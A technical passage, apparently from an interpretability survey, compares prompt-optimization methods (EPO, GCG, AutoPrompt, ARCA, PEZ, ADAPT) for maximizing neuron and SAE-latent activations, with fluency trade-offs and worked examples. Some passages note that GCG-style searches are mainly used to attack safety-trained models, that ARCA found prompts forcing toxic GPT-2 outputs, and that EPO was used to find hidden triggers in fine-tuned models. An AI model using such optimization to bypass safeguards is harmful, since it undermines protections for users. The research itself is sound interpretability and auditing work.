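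All seven "dog" prompts win at some weight, and so do the seven that Thompson and colleagues list for "AI" and the seven for "grand", within rounding. These published lists are not evidence that text frontiers have no dents, because a method that keeps only the winners of weighted sums would produce lists like these even if the dents held many good prompts.

Using only a few weights can also miss prompts that lie above the line. If the invented prompt had a logit difference of 4.0 instead of 3.8, it would lie just above the line and score highest for weights between about 0.31 and 0.35. None of the eight weights is in that range; the closest are 0.19 and 0.37. Adding more weights would fix this problem, but no number of weights would find a prompt in a true dent.

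Keeping a record of every tested prompt would help with both. The settings of Thompson and colleagues imply up to 76,800 tests in a run (300 rounds, with 32 variants of each of 8 prompts), and the search already computes activation and cross-entropy for every one. Comparing these records by dominance would recover any prompt in a dent that the search happened to test. It wouldn't steer the search toward such prompts, because the combined score would still determine which prompts are kept for the next round.

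### Limits and thresholds instead of a price

Engineers often avoid the problem by maximizing one quantity while keeping the other below a limit, then repeating this with other limits. With a limit of 7.5 nats, this method would select the invented prompt straight away. A limit is also easier to explain than a weight because a researcher can base it on the cross-entropy of ordinary text.

A strict limit is awkward to use during the search, though. A search that starts from random tokens will usually begin far above the limit, where every candidate fails equally. The limit would also reject a prompt slightly above it, even if one more replacement would bring the prompt back under. A penalty that grows gradually avoids both problems and gives gradient methods a direction to follow.

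Graham and colleagues combine the two. Their searches with EPO use the weighted score, and afterwards they compare methods by the strongest output with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. They chose these bounds to match human-written text, and the lower one is there to exclude repetition. In the SAE experiments that maximized the highest activation in the prompt, the band kept these shares of the texts:

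| Source of the texts | Texts | Within 3–9 nats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 838 | 754 | 90% |
| GCG | 306 | 124 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 612 | 261 | 43% |
| Top dataset examples | 1,011 | 803 | 79% |

The band excludes more than half of GPT-4o's texts and a fifth of the passages from an ordinary corpus. Most of the excluded GPT-4o texts were probably below 3 nats, because GPT-4o normally writes predictable prose. The Pile figures also suggest that the lower bound is too high. If cross-entropy is roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of 12-token slices fall below 3 nats, and longer passages tend to be even more predictable. The upper bound is loose, since 9 nats is a perplexity of about 8,100 and the "dog" prompt with the stray brackets, at 8.81, would pass. These figures come from different models and prompt lengths, so they are only roughly comparable, but the band seems better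 at removing extreme gibberish than at identifying natural text.

The limit on cross-entropy can change which method looks better. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile, using random directions in the residual stream as targets. EPO reached the highest scores when there was no limit, but the scan did slightly better when they counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 nats.

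ADAPT, the search method that Cardoso and colleagues propose, can apply a penalty only above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{score}(t) = f(t) - \lambda \max(0,\, H(t) - \tau)$$

Below the threshold, extra fluency doesn't improve the score. Giving up activation for text that is even more predictable than ordinary prose therefore has no benefit, which should reduce the pull towards stock phrases and repetition. With $\tau = 5.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, the best "dog" prompt has a logit difference of 3.59. The plain weighted score at $\lambda = 1$ would select the prompt with 3.24 instead, because it still penalizes the 0.5 nats between the two. A threshold can also select prompts in a dent. With $\tau = 7$ and $\lambda = 1$, the invented prompt keeps its full score of 3.8, while the prompt at 8.81 nats drops to 2.76.

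### Changing the weight during the search

ADAPT also changes the fluency weight as the search proceeds. At step $i$ the weight is

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(i - i_{\text{mid}})}}$$

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near zero and levels off at $\lambda_{\max}$. It reaches half its maximum at step $i_{\text{mid}}$, and $s$ sets its steepness. Cardoso and colleagues set $\lambda_{\max}$ to 3 and ran 25 steps. Their list of settings doesn't include the midpoint, the steepness or the threshold. With a midpoint of 12 and a steepness of 0.5, for example, the weight would be 0.007 at the start, 0.36 at step 8, 1.5 at step 12 and 2.6 at step 16.

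This schedule first favors text that activates the target, then makes the text more natural. The order matters most for a latent that is inactive at the start, when fluency alone would steer the search. However, the search may settle on a strange prompt with high activation that no single replacement can make more fluent without losing most of the activation.

ADAPT uses a cross-entropy penalty to influence which prompts survive, but at the end it returns the survivor with the highest activation, regardless of cross-entropy. A researcher who needs a readable prompt could instead choose the survivor with the best full score, or the one with the highest activation among those below a cross-entropy limit.

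### Why each target needs its own weight

The weight is measured in units of activation per nat, so it depends on the scale of the target. If every activation is multiplied by a constant $c$, then

$$c f(t) - \lambda H(t) = c\left(f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{c} H(t)\right)$$

The factor outside the brackets doesn't affect which prompt scores highest, so the search behaves exactly as if the activations had stayed the same and the weight had shrunk to $\lambda / c$.

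If the "dog" scores were ten times larger, the weights at which the winner changes would be ten times larger too. Weights from 0.1 to 10 would then select only the four strongest prompts and never the three most fluent. If the scores were ten times smaller, the same weights would select only the four most fluent prompts and never the three strongest.

The weights in different papers aren't comparable because the activations are on different scales. Thompson and colleagues used 0.1 to 10 for neurons and logits in Pythia-12B. Shabalin and colleagues used 1 to 20 for dot products in Gemma 1 2B, and Cardoso and colleagues used 0.1 to 15 when they ran EPO on latents in Gemma 2 2B. The wider ranges don't imply more fluent prompts.

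The same problem arises within a single model. Cardoso and colleagues gave ADAPT the same maximum weight of 3 in every layer, although top activations in Gemma 2 2B are typically much higher in later layers. A prompt three nats above the threshold would receive a penalty of 9, which would cancel nearly all the activation of a latent that peaks at 10 but little of one that peaks at 200. The fluency penalty was therefore probably much stronger in early layers than in late ones.

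A simple correction is to divide the activation by that of the top dataset example, $a_{\text{top}}$, before applying the weight:

$$L(t) = \frac{f(t)}{a_{\text{top}}} - \lambda' H(t)$$

With $\lambda' = 0.1$, one nat of penalty offsets a tenth of the top activation for any target. This is equivalent to an ordinary weight of 1 for the latent that peaks at 10 and 20 for the one that peaks at 200. For a new direction without dataset examples, the standard deviation over random prompts can replace $a_{\text{top}}$.

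Rescaling doesn't make one weight right for every target, because frontiers also differ in shape. One target may respond to a common phrase that barely reduces fluency, while another may need a rare combination of tokens. Shabalin and colleagues found that some latents depend only on the few tokens just before them. A high fluency weight is easy to use for these latents, but the extra text it produces reveals little about them. The legalization and Wonder Woman pair, by contrast, needed a very low weight. Thompson and colleagues concluded that they had no reliable rule for choosing the weight in advance, so EPO searches with several weights at once and leaves the choice to the researcher.

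## Using gradients to choose which token to replace

GCG and its relatives try to raise the score, whether or not it includes a fluency term, by changing one token at a time. With a 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 600,000 such changes, and measuring the exact effect of each one requires running the model on the changed prompt. One forward and one backward pass through the model give a rough estimate of the effect of every change, so the search needs to test only a few.

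### Estimating every swap at once

Hold every token but one fixed, and write $f(x)$ for the score as a function of the embedding $x$ at the remaining position. Let $W$ be the embedding matrix, with one row per token, and let $e_a$ be the one-hot vector of token $a$. The lookup is then

$$x_a = W^{T} e_a$$

This formula also works for vectors that are not one-hot, so we can differentiate $f$ with respect to the entries of $e_a$, even though no prompt can contain nine tenths of one token and a tenth of another. By the chain rule,

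$$g = \frac{\partial f}{\partial e} = W\,\nabla f(x_a)$$

The vector $g$ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for token $b$ is the dot product $x_b \cdot \nabla f(x_a)$, and one matrix multiplication computes all 50,000 entries.

Replacing $a$ with $b$ lowers entry $a$ of the one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and raises entry $b$ from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the score is therefore

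$$f(x_b) - f(x_a) \approx g_b - g_a = \nabla f(x_a) \cdot (x_b - x_a)$$

The right-hand side multiplies the slope at the current token by the distance the embedding moves. This product is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so it leaves out any change in the slope between $x_a$ and $x_b$. The estimate would be exact if $f$ were linear.

At a single position, $g_a$ is the same for every candidate, so we can rank them by $g_b$ alone. To compare swaps at different positions, we also need to subtract $g_a$.

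### From flipped letters to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to fool a classifier that read news articles character by character. In an article about a South African township, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. To find several changes that worked together, HotFlip kept a handful of the best partial solutions and recomputed the gradient after each change. It ranked changes by the estimate alone, without running the model to compare them. Checking every change exactly would have multiplied the number of runs by the length of the text times the size of the alphabet, or 14,000 for 200 characters and an alphabet of 70.

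Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) added that check in *AutoPrompt*. They wanted to find out what knowledge models like BERT contain without further training, so they searched for a few "trigger" tokens to add to every input. Each step takes one trigger position, shortlists the $k$ tokens with the highest $g_b$, runs the model with each of them, and keeps the one that performs best. For judging film reviews, the search produced "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", followed by a blank for the model to fill in. With these words after each review, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for the hand-written "this movie was".

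GCG followed in 2023. Its main change is to draw each step's candidates from all positions in the prompt instead of one. People usually use such searches to attack safety-trained models, according to *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), but the procedure works for any score with a usable gradient.

By the chain rule above, gradients with respect to token embeddings and gradients with respect to one-hot vectors give the same estimate for every swap. Descriptions of these methods sometimes overstate the difference. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) write that AutoPrompt predicts more accurately than HotFlip, and that it uses embedding gradients while HotFlip and GCG use one-hot gradients. Since the estimates are the same, AutoPrompt's advantage over HotFlip must come from testing several candidates.

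### One step of GCG

EPO uses GCG's step to produce new prompts. With the settings of Thompson and colleagues, a step for a single prompt of 12 tokens goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and backpropagate from the score to the one-hot vectors, which gives an estimate for every token at every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the 512 tokens with the highest estimates.
3. Make 32 copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
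4. Run the model on all 32 copies and compute their actual scores.
5. Keep the copy with the best score and start again from there.

The shortlists contain $12 \times 512 = 6{,}144$ swaps, about 1% of the 600,000 possible ones. That is still too many to test at every step, so each step tests only 32 of them. A run of 300 steps tests 9,600 variants of a prompt, fewer than 2% of the number that a single exhaustive step would test.

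The drawback is that a step rarely finds the best available swap. Even if that swap is on a shortlist, 32 random draws include it only about 0.5% of the time. The search therefore relies on many swaps being good enough, which is a reasonable assumption early in a run but less so later, when few improvements remain.

In the published description of EPO, the last step selects from the 32 variants and excludes the old prompt, so the score goes down if every variant is worse. That can help the search leave a poor prompt, but the final prompt may not be the best one of the run, which is another reason to record every tested prompt.

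Thompson and colleagues shortlisted 32 tokens per position instead of 512 in their work on attacks. In their experience, a short list makes the search converge faster but produces much less fluent prompts. They suggest starting with a short list and lengthening it during the run, though they hadn't tested these settings systematically.

### Why the search tests its candidates

A small example shows how the estimate can go wrong. Suppose that embeddings have only two entries and that the score is

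$$f(x) = 0.5x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.5x_2^2$$

The current token has the embedding $(1, 0)$ and a score of 0.5. The gradient is $(0.5,\ 2 - 3x_2)$, which equals $(0.5,\ 2)$ at the current token. There are two possible replacements:

| Candidate's embedding | Change in embedding | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The gradient ranks the swap to $(0, 1)$ first, even though that swap leaves the score unchanged. On the straight line from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, the score rises to 0.875 at the halfway point and then falls back to 0.5. The gradient gives only the slope at the start of that line, and there is no token at the halfway point. A search that relied on the gradient estimate would choose $(0, 1)$, whereas running the model on both candidates shows that $(3, 0)$ is better.

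The misleading candidate is also the nearer one, at a distance of 1.41 from the current token compared with 2 for the other. The estimate for $(3, 0)$ is exact because the score is a straight line in that direction. How wrong an estimate can be depends on both distance and curvature. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

$$\text{error} \leq \tfrac{1}{2} L \,\lVert x_b - x_a \rVert^2$$

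In the example $L$ is 3, so the errors could be as large as 3 and 6. They are actually 1.5 and 0.

Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, prove a related guarantee for a different task, drawing random samples from a distribution over discrete variables. Their sampler uses the same first-order estimate to decide which variable to change. Per step, it is at least $c$ times as efficient as a sampler that computes the effect of every change exactly, where

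$$c = e^{-\frac{1}{2} L D^2}$$

and $D$ is the length of the largest permitted move. For a simple physical model of weakly interacting magnets on a grid, $c$ is 0.67 however large the grid. A token swap moves a one-hot vector by $\sqrt{2}$, which makes $c = e^{-L}$. The guarantee is then 0.37 for $L = 1$ and less than 0.01 for $L = 5$. A transformer stacks dozens of nonlinear layers between the tokens and a late target, so $L$ could easily be large enough to make the guarantee useless. That doesn't prove that the estimate is bad in practice, only that smoothness arguments won't show that it is good.

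### How often the gradient is right

Cardoso and colleagues measured the estimate's reliability on 50 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they took the two finished GCG runs with the highest and lowest final activations and revisited the intermediate prompts. They generated 128 new single-token variants, half with GCG from a shortlist of 1,024 tokens and half by sampling from the model's next-token predictions. Then they examined the gradient ranks of the variants that raised the activation. They also tried tokens drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary.

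| Source of the replacement tokens | Gradient ranks of the swaps that helped |
|---|---|
| GCG's shortlist of 1,024 | Almost even across the shortlist |
| The whole vocabulary, at random | More among the better ranks |
| The model's predictions | Many at the best ranks, an even spread in the middle, and another cluster at the worst ranks |

Tokens near the top of the shortlist were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom. But when they did help, they tended to help more, and the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. This fits Thompson and colleagues' experience that a shorter list speeds up convergence.

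Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the estimate has a poor signal-to-noise ratio. This fairly describes how it orders tokens within the shortlist, but the 1,024 shortlisted tokens are only the top 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000. The estimate could be quite good at separating those tokens from the rest and still be nearly useless for ordering them. The uniform draws suggest something like this, since improvements were more common at better ranks when the test covered the whole vocabulary. The paper shows these results as histograms without success rates, so it remains unclear how much better a shortlisted token is than a random one.

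The cluster at the worst ranks is more worrying, because GCG would never test those tokens. They were mostly punctuation and formatting, and some raised the activation even though the gradient predicted they would lower it. Part of the cluster may exist only because the model often proposes commas and line breaks, which the gradient ranks low. Even so, a latent that responds to a semicolon or a line break could be hard to maximize with a search that takes all its candidates from the gradient's shortlist.

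### Getting better estimates

Wu and colleagues attribute the gradient estimate's errors to the distance between the embeddings of the current token and its replacement. They searched for glitch tokens, which a language model fails to repeat correctly when asked, by using the gradient to find tokens that left the model unusually uncertain about its next prediction. Their search applies the estimate only to the 32 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the current one, then tests the best eight. It found about 10% more glitch tokens in its first 1,000 guesses than the best earlier detectors. Those detectors look for unusual patterns in the embeddings, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the restriction to near neighbours contributed.

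Restricting the search to near neighbours could harm activation maximization. In Bäuerle and Wexler's experiment, the tokens around "for" barely activated the neuron, so nothing would have led such a search toward it. The toy example also suggests this risk, since the nearer candidate was the bad one.

An alternative is to estimate the slope from more than one place. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, do this in a method called ARCA. To update a position, ARCA puts several random tokens $v_1, \dots, v_k$ there in turn, computes the gradient at each of them, and ranks every token $b$ by its dot product with the average:

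$$\text{rank score}(b) = x_b \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla f(x_{v_j})$$

It then runs the model on the highest-ranked tokens and keeps the best, as AutoPrompt does, before moving on to the next position.

In the toy example, the gradient is $(0.5, 2)$ at both $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, but $(0.5, -1)$ at $(0, 1)$, where the score falls as the second coordinate increases. The average of the three is $(0.5, 1)$, which predicts gains of 0.5 for $(0, 1)$ and 1.0 for $(3, 0)$, so the better candidate now ranks first. The estimate for $(0, 1)$ is still too high, because two of the three gradients were taken where the score rises with the second coordinate.

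Jones and colleagues tested ARCA by choosing a short toxic comment and searching for a prompt that the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 would complete with exactly those words. They counted only comments for which at least one run of any method succeeded, since some comments may be impossible to produce. For comments of three tokens, the success rates were:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ARCA | 58% |
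| AutoPrompt | 29% |
| GBDA, a relaxation that uses the Gumbel-softmax trick | 4% |

The ARCA paper attributes the method's lead over AutoPrompt to averaging gradients, because the two methods otherwise rank tokens the same way on this task. The lead was smaller for prompts that GPT-2 completes with a US senator's name, at 72% against 58%. The paper doesn't compare ARCA with GCG, which came later, and ARCA's targets are outputs rather than neurons or latents. Thompson and colleagues mention averaging as a possible improvement to EPO but didn't try it. It would use more compute per step, since every extra gradient requires another pass through the model, though a GPU can run these passes in parallel.

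ARCA also corrects an error that matters for any search that rewards probable text. The gradient with respect to a token's input embedding captures how the token affects the predictions for later tokens, but not how probable the token itself is. The last token of a text has no later tokens to affect, so its gradient is zero even if the token is very improbable. ARCA reads each candidate's own probability directly from the model's output, which gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at that position. In a task where the search had to choose both a harmless prompt and its toxic completion, ARCA reliably found examples and AutoPrompt never did.

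### Keeping a continuous vector

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, take a different route with a method called PEZ. It has no shortlist. PEZ keeps a continuous vector $p$ for each position, but evaluates the model only on real tokens. At every step, it finds the token embedding nearest to $p$, computes the gradient there, and adds the gradient to $p$ itself:

$$p \leftarrow p + \eta\,\nabla f\big(\text{nearest}(p)\big)$$

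where $\eta$ is the step size. After the last step, the nearest tokens become the prompt.

Keeping $p$ lets small steps add up until the nearest token changes. Suppose there are two tokens on a line, at 0 and 1, and the search starts at 0 with a gradient that is always 1 and a step size of 0.1. A method that replaces the vector with its nearest token after every step moves to 0.1, goes back to 0, and never gets further. PEZ keeps the 0.1 and adds to it, so after six steps $p$ is at 0.6, its nearest token is the one at 1, and the prompt changes. Wen and colleagues borrowed the idea from the training of networks whose weights can take only a few values, where rounding after every step also erases small updates.

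PEZ also avoids the main weakness of optimizing freely and converting to tokens at the end, because it computes every gradient at an actual prompt. But it moves the vector along the accumulated gradients without comparing candidates, so when the nearest token changes, the new one is not guaranteed to score higher. In the toy example, PEZ would first move the vector mostly in the direction of $(0, 1)$, because the gradient there is four times as steep in $x_2$ as in $x_1$.

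It is unclear from the published results whether this matters. Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find captions for images and prompts for text classification. The captions mixed informative words such as "milkyway" and "campfire" with non-words. GPT-2 Large classified film reviews correctly 88.1% of the time with PEZ's prompts, and 87.6% and 88.3% of the time with prompts from two competing methods. The paper calls one of these methods AutoPrompt, but this variant converts the vector to tokens after every step and doesn't test candidates. The experiment therefore compares only ways of following the gradient, and we don't know how PEZ would do against a search that tests its swaps.

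### Runs that end in different places

A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck even if it tests every swap, so better estimates would not solve every problem. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important word made of two tokens. Suppose a vocabulary splits "Italian" into "Ital" and "ian", and "Spanish" into "Span" and "ish", and the target responds to "Spanish". Changing one token of "Italian" gives "Spanian" or "Italish". Either is less fluent than the original and may not activate the target at all, so the search keeps "Italian".

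Considering pairs of swaps would get around this, but even with shortlists of 512 tokens there are about 17 million pairs in a 12-token prompt. The gradient helps little in choosing among them, because its estimate for a pair is the sum of the estimates for the two single swaps, which leaves out the extra activation that the tokens produce only together. PEZ can change several tokens in the same step, but it relies on the same gradients.

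Where a run gets stuck depends on its starting tokens and on which swaps it randomly draws. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times from different random tokens on the Pythia-12B neuron that responds to "for example". The highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs, or from 0 to 8.6 when counting only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5 nats. Many unrelated prompts produce activations of up to 5 in this neuron, so a researcher who had only the worst run would probably not have guessed what the neuron responds to most strongly.

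Those runs differed in both their starting prompts and their random draws. To separate the two effects, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts on 50 latents, with an emphasis on difficult ones. The prompts were those with the best and worst average results among six in an earlier GCG benchmark. A language model had written the best one, and the worst consisted of random tokens. The median gap between the best and worst of three runs from the same prompt was 20% of the top dataset example's activation. If that example has an activation of 50, the random choice of swaps alone typically produces a gap of about 10.

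The written prompt beat the random one in 62% of configurations, but this is weaker evidence for fluent starting prompts than it looks. Cardoso and colleagues chose the two prompts because they came first and last out of six, so the gap between them may be larger than between a typical written prompt and a typical random one. With only one prompt of each kind, the advantage could also come from the particular words rather than from fluency. And if each of the 50 latents counts as one configuration, the written prompt won 31 of 50, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often about 6% of the time.

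A simple precaution is to run the search from several different starts and keep the best result, as Cardoso and colleagues did with six prompts in their main GCG benchmark. If a single run has a 30% chance of finding what activates the target, six independent runs have about an 88% chance ($1 - 0.7^6$) but use six times the compute.

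## Evolutionary search along the whole trade-off

EPO also runs several searches in parallel, but it gives each one its own fluency weight and shares candidate prompts among them. A single run therefore returns prompts ranging from fluent ones that activate the target moderately to jumbled ones that activate it strongly.

### One round of the search

EPO keeps a population of $M$ prompts and a list of $M$ fluency weights, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_M$. Each weight has one place in the population, or slot. The prompts start as random tokens or as text that the researcher supplies, and their length stays the same throughout. In the description by Thompson and colleagues, a round goes as follows:

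1. In each slot, make $r$ children of the prompt $t^i$. Each child is a copy with one token swapped, as in GCG, using shortlists of $k$ tokens per position. The gradient behind the shortlists comes from the full score $L_{\lambda_i}(t^i)$, including its fluency term.
2. Run the model on all $M \times r$ children and record their activation and cross-entropy.
3. For each weight, score all $M \times r$ children and put the best one in that weight's slot.

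With $M = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the procedure is GCG, because there is only one prompt and the score depends only on activation. Adding more weights to step 3 takes almost no extra compute, because the two numbers from step 2 are enough to score a child under any weight.

The shortlists differ between slots because the gradient includes the fluency term. At a fluency weight of 10, tokens that make the prompt more predictable rank high, while at 0.1 the ranking depends mostly on activation. AutoDAN, an attack algorithm that writes its prompt from left to right, computes the fluency term separately from the gradient when it shortlists tokens. Thompson and colleagues think this would probably make the fluency reward more reliable, but it would add another setting to tune, so they kept the single gradient.

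### Why one child can fill several slots

Step 3 selects with replacement: a child that wins one slot stays in the pool and can win others. Suppose there are three weights and three children, with these invented values and the best score at each weight in bold:

| Child | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 8.0 | **4.20** | −3.00 | −75.0 |
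| B | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.12 | **0.70** | **−33.5** |
| C | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.60 | −2.00 | −38.0 |

B wins two slots. Without replacement, it could fill only one and C would fill the other, even though B is better on both measures. A third of the next round's tests would then go to variants of C. Thompson and colleagues report that selection without replacement performed substantially worse, and this waste is probably part of the reason.

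With $r = 32$, B would have 64 children in the next round, half from a shortlist for $\lambda = 1$ and half from one for $\lambda = 10$. The search therefore tests more variants of a good prompt without a special rule.

Good changes can also spread between slots, which couldn't happen if each weight had its own separate search. If the slot with the highest weight produces a fluent phrase that happens to activate the target strongly, a slot with a lower weight can adopt it in the same round.

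The disadvantage is that the population fills up with near-copies. For a neuron in layer 17 of Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues list 12 prompts from a single run. Nine are variations on one sentence, such as "Theater® is the latest hit on TV, streaming online or" and "Museum™ is the interactive hit on TV, streaming online or". The other three are variations on "UCLA section, The CW incarnate ABC form currently 24 USA", so the 12 prompts give a researcher roughly two independent clues about the neuron.

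The number of texts in Graham and colleagues' results suggests the same thing. They ran EPO three times on each of 102 latents, with eight slots per run, but their results contain only 838 texts, fewer than three per run. Either one prompt often filled several slots, or they discarded prompts that others dominated.

### A shared population or separate runs

Cardoso and colleagues compared EPO with GCG on 486 latents. EPO kept a population of six prompts, while GCG optimized six prompts independently and kept the strongest. GCG reached the higher activation on 63% of latents. They attribute this to EPO selecting across its whole population, which quickly converges on minor variations of one prompt. In their view, EPO works like a single GCG run that uses the rest of its compute to look for more fluent versions of the prompt it has found.

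The comparison measures only activation, though, and most of EPO's slots were partly optimizing for fluency. It therefore doesn't show which method finds better fluent prompts.

Graham and colleagues found the opposite. When they counted only texts within their fluency range, EPO beat GCG on 92% of latents. Without that filter, EPO's texts still averaged 3.33 times the activation of the top dataset example, compared with 2.18 times for GCG. But their GCG was EPO with a population of one, so each GCG run probably tested an eighth as many candidates as each EPO run.

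The two results are compatible. Eight linked slots do better than one slot, and six separate searches do better than six linked slots if only activation matters. Nobody has published a comparison of EPO with the same number of independent searches that each include a fluency reward, which would settle which approach is better for fluent prompts.

ADAPT divides its population into groups to get some of both. In the benchmark it had three groups, each with two guaranteed slots for its own best prompts. The remaining slots went to the candidates that improved most on their own group's previous best, but no group could take more than twice its proportional share of these slots. A group that has found a strong prompt can therefore get more tests without eliminating the others. ADAPT also differs from EPO in how it starts and how it proposes tokens, so its results don't show how much the groups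 contribute.

### Restarts

Thompson and colleagues found that both GCG and EPO often get stuck at local optima, so every 30 rounds they reduce the population to one prompt. They draw a weight $\lambda_r$ at random between 0.667 and 6 and keep the prompt that scores best at that weight. Its children then refill the population.

The "dog" prompts from earlier can serve as an example, although they come from two runs. If those seven prompts were the population, their chances of surviving a restart would be:

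| Logit difference | Cross-entropy | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 4.28 | 0% |
| 0.97 | 4.51 | 16% |
| 1.13 | 4.54 | 46% |
| 3.24 | 5.34 | 37% |
| 3.59 | 5.83 | 1% |
| 4.57 | 8.81 | 0% |
| 4.62 | 9.84 | 0% |

The two strongest prompts, which contain stray brackets and punctuation, never survive a restart. This is probably why $\lambda_r$ is limited to moderate values. A slot with a low weight tends to end up with a strange prompt that no single replacement improves. After a restart, the search in that slot begins again from more ordinary text and may find a stronger prompt.

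Right after a restart the frontier is much worse, because it consists of a single prompt. Thompson and colleagues report that ten rounds later the prompts are typically substantially better at every point along the frontier. They don't report any runs without restarts, so we don't know how much restarts help. They evidently saved the prompts from before each restart, because a population of eight couldn't otherwise produce a list of 12.

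However, each restart keeps one prompt, and every later prompt in the run descends from it. If the whole population has converged on a poor solution, the search resumes from that solution. Graham and colleagues list local optima among EPO's main limitations, even with restarts.

### Settings and cost

Researchers have run EPO with very different settings. Thompson and colleagues used it on Pythia-12B, Shabalin and colleagues on Gemma 1 2B, and Graham and colleagues on SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used it to find short prompts that make chat models less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. They subtracted the average activations on other examples from the average on sycophantic ones, then searched for text whose activations point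 away from the resulting direction. They did the same for two other traits.

| Model | Tokens per prompt | Slots (M) | Children per prompt (r) | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 12 | 8 | 32 | 300 |
| Gemma 1 2B | 20 | 8 | 128 | 750 |
| Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B (SAE latents) | 36 | 8 | not stated | 150 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B (traits) | 8 | 100 | not stated | 1,000 |

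A full run on Pythia-12B tests 76,800 candidates, which total about 920,000 tokens of text. It also needs 2,400 gradient computations, one for each slot in each round. The run takes 200 seconds on a single RTX A6000 graphics card, or two thirds of a second per round.

Graham and colleagues measured 1.05 seconds per round on the same type of card, although their model, Gemma 2 2B, is much smaller than Pythia-12B. Their prompts were three times as long, which explains at least part of the difference. At that speed, three runs of 150 rounds take about eight minutes per latent. Shabalin and colleagues tested 768,000 candidates per run in about five minutes on TPUs, Google's AI chips. That is ten times as many candidates as Thompson and colleagues tested.

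The useful number of rounds seems to depend on the goal. Thompson and colleagues plotted one run at several stages, and much of the later progress was at low cross-entropy. A longer run may therefore improve fluency more than it raises the highest activation. Graham and colleagues stopped after 50 rounds when searching for hidden triggers in fine-tuned models, because further rounds did not help.

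### Short and long shortlists

Thompson and colleagues saw faster convergence with short lists because these concentrate the tests on the swaps that the gradient ranks highest. The 32 children of a 12-token prompt cover about 0.5% of the shortlisted swaps when $k = 512$, and up to 8% when $k = 32$.

The loss of fluency may occur because ordinary connecting words rarely make the top 32. A short list would also exclude even more of the punctuation and formatting tokens that the gradient undervalues. A list that grows during the run would let the search find a promising region quickly and then have enough options to keep improving. Thompson and colleagues chose their published settings for variety rather than speed, and they warn that EPO fails to produce fluent text if the settings are poor.

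In an experiment by Saini and colleagues, dropping the gradient altogether produced worse prompts. They replaced the shortlists with random tokens and measured how often the models still gave sycophantic, false or short-sighted answers. The models did so more often for all nine combinations of model and trait. On average, they gave the unwanted answer 62% of the time without any added prompt, 58% with prompts from the random version, and 46% with prompts from the gradient-guided one.

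This fits the idea that the gradient is better at ruling out useless tokens than at ranking the shortlisted ones. The percentages are limited evidence, though, because they describe the models' answers rather than the score that the search maximized. A prompt can move the activations as intended and still have little effect on the answers.

### How much runs differ

Over 60 random starts on the "example" neuron, the top of the frontier ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Each run included restarts, which gave it several chances to escape a local optimum, but some runs still ended far below the others.

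A single run that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to find. On the same neuron, at a cross-entropy of about 4 nats, the combined prompts from all 60 runs reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the top dataset examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. A researcher who had done only one run might have concluded that the dataset was better, but 60 runs take more than three hours on one GPU.

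Studies start the search from different prompts. Thompson and colleagues always began with random tokens, while Graham and colleagues used random passages of web text when they searched for latents. Saini and colleagues compared random tokens with a phrase related to the goal. Their searches from random tokens often ended in fragments of several languages. The search that started from "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" ended at "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", and the share of unwanted answers fell from 71% to 52%.

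Starting with a meaningful phrase makes sense if the aim is to change a model's behaviour. The drawback for interpretation is that the result may reflect the researcher's guess more than the target. For example, if a search starts and ends with phrases about honesty, that does not show that honesty activates the direction most.

### Random directions in the residual stream

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO most systematically on directions that nobody had chosen for their meaning. They drew 50 random vectors at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B (4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28), which gave them 350 targets. For each one, they looked for text whose normalized residual stream pointed as far as possible in that direction, using three methods:

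- 1,024 prompts of random tokens
- a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile
- EPO

Some directions are much easier to activate than others, so each result was expressed as the number of standard deviations above the average activation of random prompts along the same direction.

| Method | Without a fluency limit | EPO limited to cross-entropy below 6 |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | Highest | Slightly below the scan |
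| Scan of the Pile | Between the two | Slightly above EPO |
| Random prompts | Lowest | Lowest |

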